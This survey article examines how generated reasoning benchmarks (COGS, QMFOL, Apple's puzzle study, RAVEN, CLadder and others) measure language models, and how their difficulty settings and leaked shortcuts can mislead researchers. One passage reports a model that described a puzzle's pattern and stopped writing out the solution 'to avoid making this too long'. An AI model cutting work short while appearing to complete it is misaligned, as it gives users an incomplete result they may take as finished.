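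The near-zero scores on COGS have a similar weakness. *ReCOGS* (2023) attributes them to details of the formulas. Phrases like "on the plate" never appear near the start of a training sentence, so they are never paired with low-numbered variables, and a model can mistake that pattern for a rule. Adding filler words such as "um" and moving phrases around raised accuracy on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" from 0 to 20.5 percent.

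Moisio and colleagues found a larger cause. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase ("a cat", "Alice" and "a cat on a mat"), so the data gives a model little evidence that any noun phrase can fill any position. They added other kinds of phrase to the training data, but never used a phrase like "the cake on the table" as a subject. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

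| Training data | Accuracy on the new position (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase | 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Clauses like "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 |
| Plurals | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4 |

The first row includes extra ordinary sentences to match the size of the largest dataset, so quantity alone doesn't explain the improvement. Results varied widely between training runs, but the trend is clear. The 2020 scores show what Transformers learned from a narrow dataset, not that they can't learn to put phrases in new places.

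This doesn't fully answer Lake and Baroni. A learner that needs to see many kinds of phrase before it generalizes, and still makes mistakes afterward, is not applying a rule the way a grammar does. Moisio and colleagues note that accuracy usually levels off below 100 percent.

### Does success show that it has them?

A model can score well and still make strange errors. One of Lake and Baroni's networks succeeded on nearly all the "turn left" commands but failed on "jump right and turn left", even though it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the longer command making that mistake.

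The graph network tested in CLUTRR scored 100 percent on clean stories but 24 percent when the stories also contained true facts that linked the same people by another path. After training on such stories, it scored 98 percent. Its original success therefore depended on each story having a single path.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. The actions in a SCAN answer depend little on one another, unlike the words of an ordinary sentence, so a simple model can do well without combining parts in any interesting way.

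Some combinations that look new are equivalent to ones a model has already learned. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested models on chains of functions. If one function returns its input unchanged, "reverse, then do nothing" gives the same result as "do nothing, then reverse", so a model that has learned one has effectively learned the other. Transformers that answered directly scored 70 to 100 percent on tests with such equivalents and close to zero on some tests without them, even with chains of only two functions. Models that wrote out their steps were more reliable, but their scores also varied considerably.

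Large language models raise a more general problem for these tests, which depend on the designer's control over the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has already seen "jump" in countless sentences and phrases like "the cake on the table" in every position. Moisio and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which such models had no trouble with COGS's new phrase positions because they were already familiar with them. Their success is evidence of a useful ability, but not that they could have worked out the pattern from COGS alone. Zhou and colleagues' 99.7 percent has a related limit. They wrote their 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so the model showed that it could apply the rules reliably to longer commands, but it did not have to discover them.

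*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) tests language models without separate training and test sets. The models describe the rules behind a dataset, and the researchers score the descriptions for errors and brevity. Models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini from early 2025, generally did better than the others, but still not well in most settings. Some of the other models wrote short descriptions that were almost entirely wrong. This method tests more directly whether a model can find rules, but it may underestimate models that use rules they can't state, as most people do with the grammar of their own language.

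## How is difficulty set, and does a harder setting need more reasoning?

Most generators have a setting that makes questions harder, such as the number of facts in a chain, the number of objects in a scene or the length of a story. Raising it can change several things at once, so accuracy at each setting may not measure only how much reasoning a model can manage.

Suppose Anna picks up a lamp and walks through 300 rooms instead of three. "Where is the lamp?" needs no more inference than before, because only her last move matters, but the model has more to read. "List every room the lamp has been in" makes it write 300 names. "What is the shortest way back?" may also make it compare routes. The questions differ in four kinds of demand:

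- *Steps to find* are the inferences a model needs to work out the answer.
- *Steps to write down* are the moves or statements the answer itself must contain.
- *Search* means trying alternatives and rejecting the ones that fail.
- *Memory load* is the amount of information the model must keep track of.

### Longer chains and invented words

RuleTaker (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) sets difficulty by depth of inference. Its program makes up facts and if-then rules, turns them into English with templates, and asks whether a statement is true or false. Given "Erin is young", "Young people are kind" and "Kind people are quiet", the statement "Erin is young" has depth 0 and "Erin is quiet" has depth 2. The questions go up to depth 5.

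Rules about people and animals let a model use what it already knows. PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, avoids this with invented words, as in "Every wumpus is a tumpus. Tumpuses are shy. Max is a wumpus." The model has no prior knowledge of whether a wumpus is shy, so it can only use the rules it is given. A later version, PrOntoQA-OOD, has proofs of depth 2 to 5 and six kinds of deduction rule.

In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that wording affects accuracy by writing the same logical structures as sentences about food, animals, universities and mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode on, scored 96.7 percent on the university questions and 77.9 percent on the mathematical ones. One question included the false premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model had to decide whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less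 than a power of 2). The premises leave this open, so the right answer was "unknown", but the model used the outside fact that Mersenne numbers are odd and answered "true".

### More candidate solutions

ZebraLogic (2025) uses logic-grid puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, who owns which pet, and so on. With n houses and m attributes, the number of ways to fill in the grid is

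(n!)ᵐ

where n! is the number of ways to arrange n things in order. Two houses and two attributes allow 2² = 4 grids. Six of each allow 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

This number limits how much search a puzzle could need, but many puzzles need far less. If the clues are "Anna lives in the first house" and "Ben lives immediately to the right of Anna", a solver can place each person in turn without guessing. A puzzle of the same size with less direct clues may force the solver to make an assumption, reach a contradiction and start again. Larger grids also require more writing and memory, so a drop in accuracy on large puzzles has several possible causes.

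### Separate settings for depth, width and distractors

Zheng and colleagues built QMFOL to vary these demands more independently. The name refers to monadic first-order logic, which can express properties of individual things ("is salty") but not relations between them ("is saltier than").

The program starts with a chain of rules, and the number of rules is the depth. For example, a chain of depth 2 might be "Every fried food is salty" and "Every salty food is popular". The program then adds an "and" condition or an "or" alternative to a randomly chosen rule, and the number of additions is the width. After two additions the rules might be

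1. Every food that is fried and cheap is salty.
2. Every salty food is popular or imported.

Together they imply that every fried and cheap food is popular or imported. If the premises add that all food is cheap and none is imported, then "Every fried food is popular" is true, and "Some fried food is not popular" is false. If they instead add that all food is fried and cheap, then "All food is popular" is unknown, because some food might be imported and unpopular.

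The program can also add *distractors*, rules that share terms with the others but never change the answer, such as "Every food that is fried and cheap is crunchy." A language model then writes the rules as English sentences and translates them back into logic, and a theorem-proving program checks that the answer is still the same. Zheng and colleagues found no errors in 50 questions they checked by hand.

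The 2,880 generated questions have depths and widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and up to 20 distractors. The table gives the percentage answered correctly. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | All questions | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 97.2 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
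| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2 | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

The top two models were about as accurate at a depth and width of 20 as at 5, so RuleTaker's depth of 5 is probably not hard for them. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell 13 percentage points between the easiest and hardest combinations of depth and width.

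The correct answer also affects difficulty, although it isn't usually considered a difficulty setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98 percent of the true statements right but only 67.5 percent of the false ones. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 11.9 percent of the false statements right and labeled nearly all the rest "unknown". A model can confirm a true statement by following the rules forward, but to reject a false one it has to find a contradiction.

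### Irrelevant text

BABILong (2024) hides the facts of bAbI stories among long passages from books. The document can grow to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but a question such as "Where is the football?" still needs the same inference. Making the document longer mostly changes how much a model must keep in memory and how hard it is to find the relevant sentences.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether extra length alone explained their results with distractors, which are irrelevant rules. Adding twenty distractors, about 600 tokens, to a question lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 76.7 to 50.4 percent. Adding 600 tokens of meaningless filler instead lowered it only to 75.7 percent. The distractors were presumably harder because the model had to consider each rule before ruling it out. The test covers one model and a short addition, so it doesn't show that BABILong's much longer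 documents are harmless.

Problem length can also mislead researchers who study a model's internal state. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly that state reacts to small random changes in the input. On generated problems about graphs (networks of connected points), the reaction weakened as the problems got harder, largely because harder problems have longer descriptions. Without a correction for length, researchers could mistake the weaker reaction for a sign of failing reasoning.

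Zhang and colleagues also scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 1 within its category, using settings such as the length of a rule chain or the size of a graph. Questions with the same score in different categories may therefore not be equally hard. Qwen3-8B answered 89 percent of the symbol-manipulation questions correctly, 76 percent of the logic questions and 20 percent of the algorithmic ones.

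### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute about difficulty settings began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple posted a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles over mathematics benchmarks because they could adjust the difficulty and because models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. They used four:

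- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a line with one empty space between the colors. They must swap sides by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other color.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
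- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of n blocks into a given arrangement.

The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The solver must move the other n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, then move the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

Checker Jumping takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps. Each of the 2n checkers travels n + 1 spaces, or 2n(n + 1) in total, and the jumps cover 2n² of them. Slides cover the remaining 2n spaces one at a time, so there are n² + 2n moves, which equals (n + 1)² − 1.

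For n = 10, Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 moves and Checker Jumping needs 120. For n = 15, they need 32,767 and 255.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each setting. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each answer could be up to 64,000 tokens long. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, though solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

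On easy settings, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium settings the reasoning models did better, and on hard settings both scored about zero. Near the difficulty where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less intermediate text, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The number of moves a puzzle takes didn't predict when the models collapsed. They solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues accepted that the number of moves isn't a measure of difficulty across different puzzles, and suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare in the training data.

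"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested prompts that included a solution method, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the models can't reliably carry out steps they are given. This is convincing for Tower of Hanoi, where the method produces the moves directly. It is less convincing for Checker Jumping, where the method tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to search.

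### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that the reported collapse came mainly from the test's design.

One objection concerns length. Lawsen estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
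|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The solution for 13 or more disks does not fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. But the accuracy of most models had collapsed before nine disks, where the solution would easily have fit. Lawsen argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and cited an output in which a model described the pattern and wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

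A simpler objection is that Shojaee and colleagues included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The simulator marked every answer to these puzzles wrong, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded almost every time, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the method, but they may have recalled it, since the program is a standard textbook exercise. Writing the program also doesn't require tracking the disks.

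### Apple's reply

In November 2025 Shojaee and colleagues posted a revised paper with an appendix answering their critics. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They said that six pairs need a boat that holds four, which changes the River Crossing puzzle's structure, but removing those puzzles meets Lawsen's objection.

Their main conclusions don't depend on the puzzles they removed. River Crossing accuracy had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is a solvable size. In Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with 10 disks, and after about 40 or 50 of the 255 with eight. The models made these mistakes long before they reached any limit.

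Another experiment tested whether randomness caused the collapse. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances for a bad one. But DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles with the randomness on and none with it off, so the random choices weren't the cause.

They rejected programs because they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They compared this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand to show their understanding to a teacher who already knows the answer. The two sides agree that the models know a method for Tower of Hanoi and make mistakes when they write out its steps, but disagree about whether those mistakes are failures of reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, sides with Apple but concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

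### What the replications found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. To remove the length problem, the researchers asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the current position. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onward, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

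River Crossing gave the opposite result. Among the solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The reason is the boat's capacity. If it holds four people, one pair can stay on board and take the others across one pair at a time. Every actor is always with the right agent, so this never breaks the safety rule. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings (99 over and 98 back), but they repeat one simple pattern. A boat for three can't carry two complete pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check each crossing against the rule. With five pairs, very few sequences work, so this puzzle needs more search than the 100-pair one even though its solution has fewer steps.

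Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, reduced how much the models had to remember. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one Tower of Hanoi move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Accuracy collapsed with even fewer disks than when the models wrote the whole solution at once, because they kept returning to earlier positions. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, but the result suggests that losing track of the disks isn't the whole problem. The models still had to choose each move, and the growing history of past moves they received may have encouraged the loops.

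### Why accuracy can collapse so suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty of nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* and tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found high accuracy on easy settings and an abrupt drop on harder ones. They hypothesized that a model carrying out a real procedure should get worse gradually, while one relying on rough patterns should fail suddenly.

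However, a sudden drop doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.8 percent of the time, however many disks there are. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.998 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 88% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 9 | 511 | 36% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 2% |

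The model's skill is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls from 88 to 2 percent because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied such mistakes directly. They gave models a rule for Tower of Hanoi that requires no planning. At step k, the solver writes k in binary and finds the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right, which tells it which disk to move. Step 6 is 110 in binary, so the solver moves disk 2. The researchers also numbered the disks in random order so that a model couldn't copy a memorized solution. They always used 10 disks and changed only the number of moves they asked for.

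Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer. Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in a model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use. The errors build up over a long text until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Because the errors are related, multiplying a fixed chance of success for each token didn't fit their data well. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

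accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. If r were 0.0001, for example, accuracy would be 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200.

The formula fitted most of their eight tasks, though it failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The fit shows that accumulated errors can produce a collapse, not that they caused every collapse Apple saw. In Apple's results with eight disks, the first mistake came after 40 or 50 moves, which implies an error rate of about 2 percent per move. At that rate a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Each move must therefore have become harder as the number of disks grew, so the number of moves alone does not fully explain the collapse.

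### Newer systems and harder steps

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system of language models solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It made several separate model calls for each step and had them vote on the next move. A long list of moves is therefore no barrier if the system around the model keeps the steps apart and corrects occasional mistakes.

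Voting helps only when most of the votes are right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and had them carry it out one move at a time, with only the current position in each prompt. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8 percent on any step. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had such steps with 15 checkers of each color. That puzzle takes 255 moves, the same number as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but its errors are concentrated in a few steps.

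The hard steps differed considerably between models, so a step's difficulty depends on the model as well as the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers for a single step disagreed, then combining predictions from neighboring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 80 percent of the puzzles with 17 checkers of each color, which each take 323 moves. The prompt contained the strategy, so this result is evidence of how well the model can carry out steps, not of whether it can find them.

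The table compares some of the settings by what they change.

| Change | Steps to find | Steps to write down | Search | Memory load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, from 8 to 10 disks | same rule | 255 to 1,023 | none if the solver knows the rule | slightly more disks, much longer record |
| River Crossing, from 5 pairs and 3 seats to 100 pairs and 4 seats | fewer, since one pattern repeats | many more | much less | more people, but always in pairs |
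| ZebraLogic, a larger grid | usually more | more | often more | more |
| QMFOL, greater depth | more | same one-word answer | little change | more rules |
| QMFOL, more distractors | same | same | more | more rules |
| BABILong, a longer document | same | same | more text to look through | much more |

Even the first column needs careful reading, because a longer chain of steps in the generator doesn't always mean a longer chain for the model. Many CLEVR questions, for example, had a shorter route to the same answer. The best evidence about difficulty comes from experiments that change the factor in one column and hold the others fixed. Raju and Netrapalli kept 10 disks and asked for more moves, and Zheng and colleagues replaced distractors with filler of the same length.

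## What shortcuts and errors do generators leave in their data?

A generator has the answer before it finishes writing the question, and the way it builds the rest of the question can reveal that answer. In bAbI, a model could answer most size questions without the story. In CLEVR, the more detailed questions about whether something exists were more likely to have the answer "no". Some later generators produced questions that revealed more about their answers. Others recorded wrong answers, so a model could reason correctly and be marked wrong.

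### Wrong options that point to the right one

RAVEN, from 2019, is a set of generated picture puzzles that resemble a common kind of intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of nine panels with the last one missing. The solver picks it from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

The generator made each wrong option by changing one property of the right one. This keeps the wrong options plausible, but it also marks the original. Here is a smaller example with four options:

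| Option | Shape | Size | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | triangle | small | black |
| B | square | large | black |
| C | triangle | large | black |
| D | triangle | large | gray |

Three of the options are triangles, three are large and three are black. Only C has all three properties, so C must be the panel that the program altered to make the others. A solver can work this out without looking at the grid. Models trained on the options alone scored far above 12.5 percent.

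A corrected version, I-RAVEN, builds the options in steps. The program starts with the large black triangle and makes a gray copy. It then makes a small copy of each, which gives large black, large gray, small black and small gray triangles. Two of the four are now large and two are black, and the program could have started from any of them. A third step doubles the options to eight. Models given only these options do about as well as guessing.

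### Logic problems with a telltale number of rules

RAVEN's leak came from a design choice that was easy to change, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a leak that comes from the subject matter itself. They generated logic problems about a person called Alice. A problem might give the facts "Alice is kind" and "Alice is tired" and the rules "If kind and tired, quiet" and "If quiet, shy", then ask whether Alice is shy. The answer is true if "Alice is shy" follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. The problems have 5 to 30 properties and up to 120 rules, and take up to six steps of inference.

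They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to answer such problems. They first proved that BERT was large enough to solve them by setting its internal numbers by hand, so that each layer applied all the rules once. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, but it was still unclear whether BERT would learn such a solution from examples.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two programs to generate the examples. The rule-first program chose facts and rules at random and then computed what followed from them. The answer-first program decided which properties would be true and then chose random facts and rules that fitted that decision. Either program can produce any problem of the permitted size, and the correct way to solve a problem is the same for both. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, by the number of steps a problem needs.

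| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answer-first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

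When BERT was trained on problems from one of two generator programs, it was nearly perfect on new problems from that program and often close to guessing on problems from the other. Training on both programs didn't help much, because BERT failed again after a small change to one of them.

In logic, adding a rule to a problem can make a new conclusion follow, but it can never stop an old one from following. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true".

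Suppose there are only three properties, kind, happy and rich, and the only fact is that Anna is kind. Rules have the form "If kind, happy", so six are possible. The problem implies that Anna is rich if it includes "If kind, rich", or if it includes both "If kind, happy" and "If happy, rich". The table counts every possible selection of rules.

| Number of rules | Selections in which "Anna is rich" follows |
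|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 or 6 | 100% |

A model can do well here without reading any of the rules, by counting them and answering "true" whenever there are three or more. "True" answers also became more common with more rules in the rule-first data, where they made up 49.9 percent of answers to problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent for those with 80.

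Other features also leak information about the answer. "True" is more likely when there are more facts and less likely when the rules are longer, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. The exact relation between each feature and the answer differs between the two programs, so a model that has learned it from one program's data will be misled by the other's.

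### Why nobody can remove every such feature

Zhang and colleagues removed one clue to the answer, the number of rules, by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number. A BERT model trained on the original data scored 95.5 percent on six-step problems from the ordinary test but 88.3 percent on the balanced ones, so it had been using the number of rules. On six-step problems from the answer-first program, a model trained on balanced data scored 68.1 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for the model trained on the original data.

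Balancing is expensive when a feature is strongly related to the answer. If 97.5 percent of a group of 1,000 problems are true, only 25 are false, so a balanced set can keep 25 of each. The program has to generate 20 problems for every one it keeps. In general, if a share p of the problems has the more common answer, the number it must generate for each one it keeps is

1 / (2(1 − p))

Combining features makes p larger. The table shows this for one group of problems.

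| Features that the problems share | Share with the answer "true" | Problems generated for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, and an average length of about 2.7 for facts and rules | 97.5% | 20 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

These are minimum figures, since other groups are more lopsided. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 110, would have required generating about 56 million problems, so Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rules. Researchers also have to think of a feature before they can remove it, and Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many possible features to list.

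Instead of discarding problems, a program could write them in matched pairs, one true and one false, that differ in a single rule. In the example about Anna, swapping "If kind, rich" for "If rich, kind" can change the answer while the number of facts, the number of rules and their lengths stay the same. This deals with all the counting features at once and takes little effort, but it would probably leave subtler ones, such as chains of rules that break off in the false problems.

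BERT answered without writing out any steps. Models that write out their reasoning have since done well on longer logic problems, such as those in QMFOL. The BERT finding still matters for any model trained on a generator's output, because a model that does well on new examples from one generator may not do well on examples from another.

### CLadder and the two numbers

CLadder (2023) is a generated set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each one describes which things influence which (the causal graph), gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery.

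The graph matters because raw numbers can mislead. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients. The drug raises recovery from 30 to 40 percent in severe cases and from 80 to 90 percent in mild ones. If 80 percent of the patients who take it are severe cases, compared with 20 percent of those who don't, then 50 percent of the first group recover and 70 percent of the second. Someone who compares only these overall rates will conclude that the drug does harm. The graph shows that severity influences both treatment and recovery, so we have to compare severe and mild cases separately.

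Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions. They found that for many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer almost every time, even when a question lists as many as seven.

Another type of question concerns two causes of the same result. Talent and good looks may both lead to fame, so among famous people the less talented may tend to be better looking, although neither affects the other. CLadder gives a correlation and asks whether one affects the other. The program that computes the answer ignores the correlation and always answers no, or yes if the question is whether one does *not* affect the other.

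Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many small decision trees. Its only inputs were features such as question length, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first is larger than the second, and whether certain phrases appear. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of three OpenAI models in their reasoning modes.

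| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an action | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Overall probability | 93.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Two causes of one result | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

A score of 90 percent on CLadder is much weaker evidence of causal reasoning than it seems, because a program that can't reason about causes scores 87 percent.

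Two years earlier, a similar check had missed the problem. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from simple features of the text, mostly single words and pairs of neighboring words. They measured success with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. With two equally common answers, 60 percent accuracy gives a κ of 0.2, the level they treated as detectable. Nine of the 19 benchmarks passed it. Clarke and colleagues cite this work as rating CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts.

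The two results are compatible. Pacchiardi and colleagues used a method that adds up a weight for each word, so it can't tell whether one probability in a question is larger than another. The random forest received that comparison as an input. A low score for one simple classifier means only that its features don't reveal the answers.

The comparison also makes the forest a little less simple than it looks, because comparing two probabilities is the right method when nothing else influences both the treatment and the result. The forest's inputs also included products of the probabilities, which are parts of the correct formula for an overall probability. Some of its 87 percent probably comes from approximating the right calculation.

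### Have the models learned CLadder's patterns?

Clarke and colleagues go further and conclude that leading models most likely do well on CLadder because they have learned its patterns from training data. The dataset has been public since 2023, many copies are online, and newer models have scored steadily higher. Their fine-tuning experiment shows that the patterns are easy to learn. Four open models scored 52 to 64 percent at first, but all four passed 80 percent after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94 percent after 16,000.

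The paper's own results are evidence against this conclusion. Models that had absorbed the generator's patterns should have done well where the patterns are strong and badly where they are weak. The pattern for two causes of one result is the easiest to learn, and the forest scored 100 percent on it, but GPT-5.2 scored 58.6 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7 percent. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, all three models scored between 89 and 94 percent, although the forest did no better than guessing.

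The public CLadder data also has an easy version, where causes push in a consistent direction in every story with real words, and a hard version, which reverses those directions. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2 percent on the easy version and 94.5 percent on the hard one, so it wasn't simply relying on the story.

The argument from exposure may therefore be right, but it is unproven. Clarke and colleagues' deletion tests, which removed parts of the questions, seem to offer more direct evidence.

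Removing the graph and background lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't reasoning about causes, since the right answer should depend on the graph. But 2,400 of the 9,866 questions are about overall probabilities or correlations, which a solver can work out from the numbers alone. In the others, a model may be able to guess the graph from the variables' everyday names or from how the numbers are broken down. For example, separate recovery rates for severe and mild cases indicate that severity matters.

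The researchers deleted the first probability, then the second, and then all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50 percent, which is chance, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher. A solver can beat chance with only one number. If a question gives a recovery rate of 90 percent with the drug and omits the rate without it, the missing rate is probably lower, so "the drug helps" is a good guess. If both rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, a solver who sees only one of them and guesses sensibly will be right 75 percent of the time. When all the numbers are gone, a model can still use common knowledge about the story, and the questions about two causes of one result never needed numbers.

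**Removing one word** is the most convincing of the three. GPT-5.2 answered one question about overall probability correctly in all 100 attempts, but got almost all of them wrong when Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with other variables, it was right only 8 percent of the time, and deleting certain unimportant words raised this to almost 100 percent. None of these words affect the probability. However, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 percent on this type of question without its reasoning mode and 99.1 percent with it, so the fragility may mostly affect answers it gives without working them out.

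### Near-chance scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on a second generated benchmark, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,200 questions about made-up events, with "yes" and "no" answers equally common in every question type and at every level of difficulty. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which leads through Yurd to Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and causes Skrim, which leads to Wrox.

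The commercial models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better with their reasoning modes on. Each model's CLadder and CounterBench scores differed by 29 to 44 points, and Clarke and colleagues concluded that performance on CLadder doesn't generalize.

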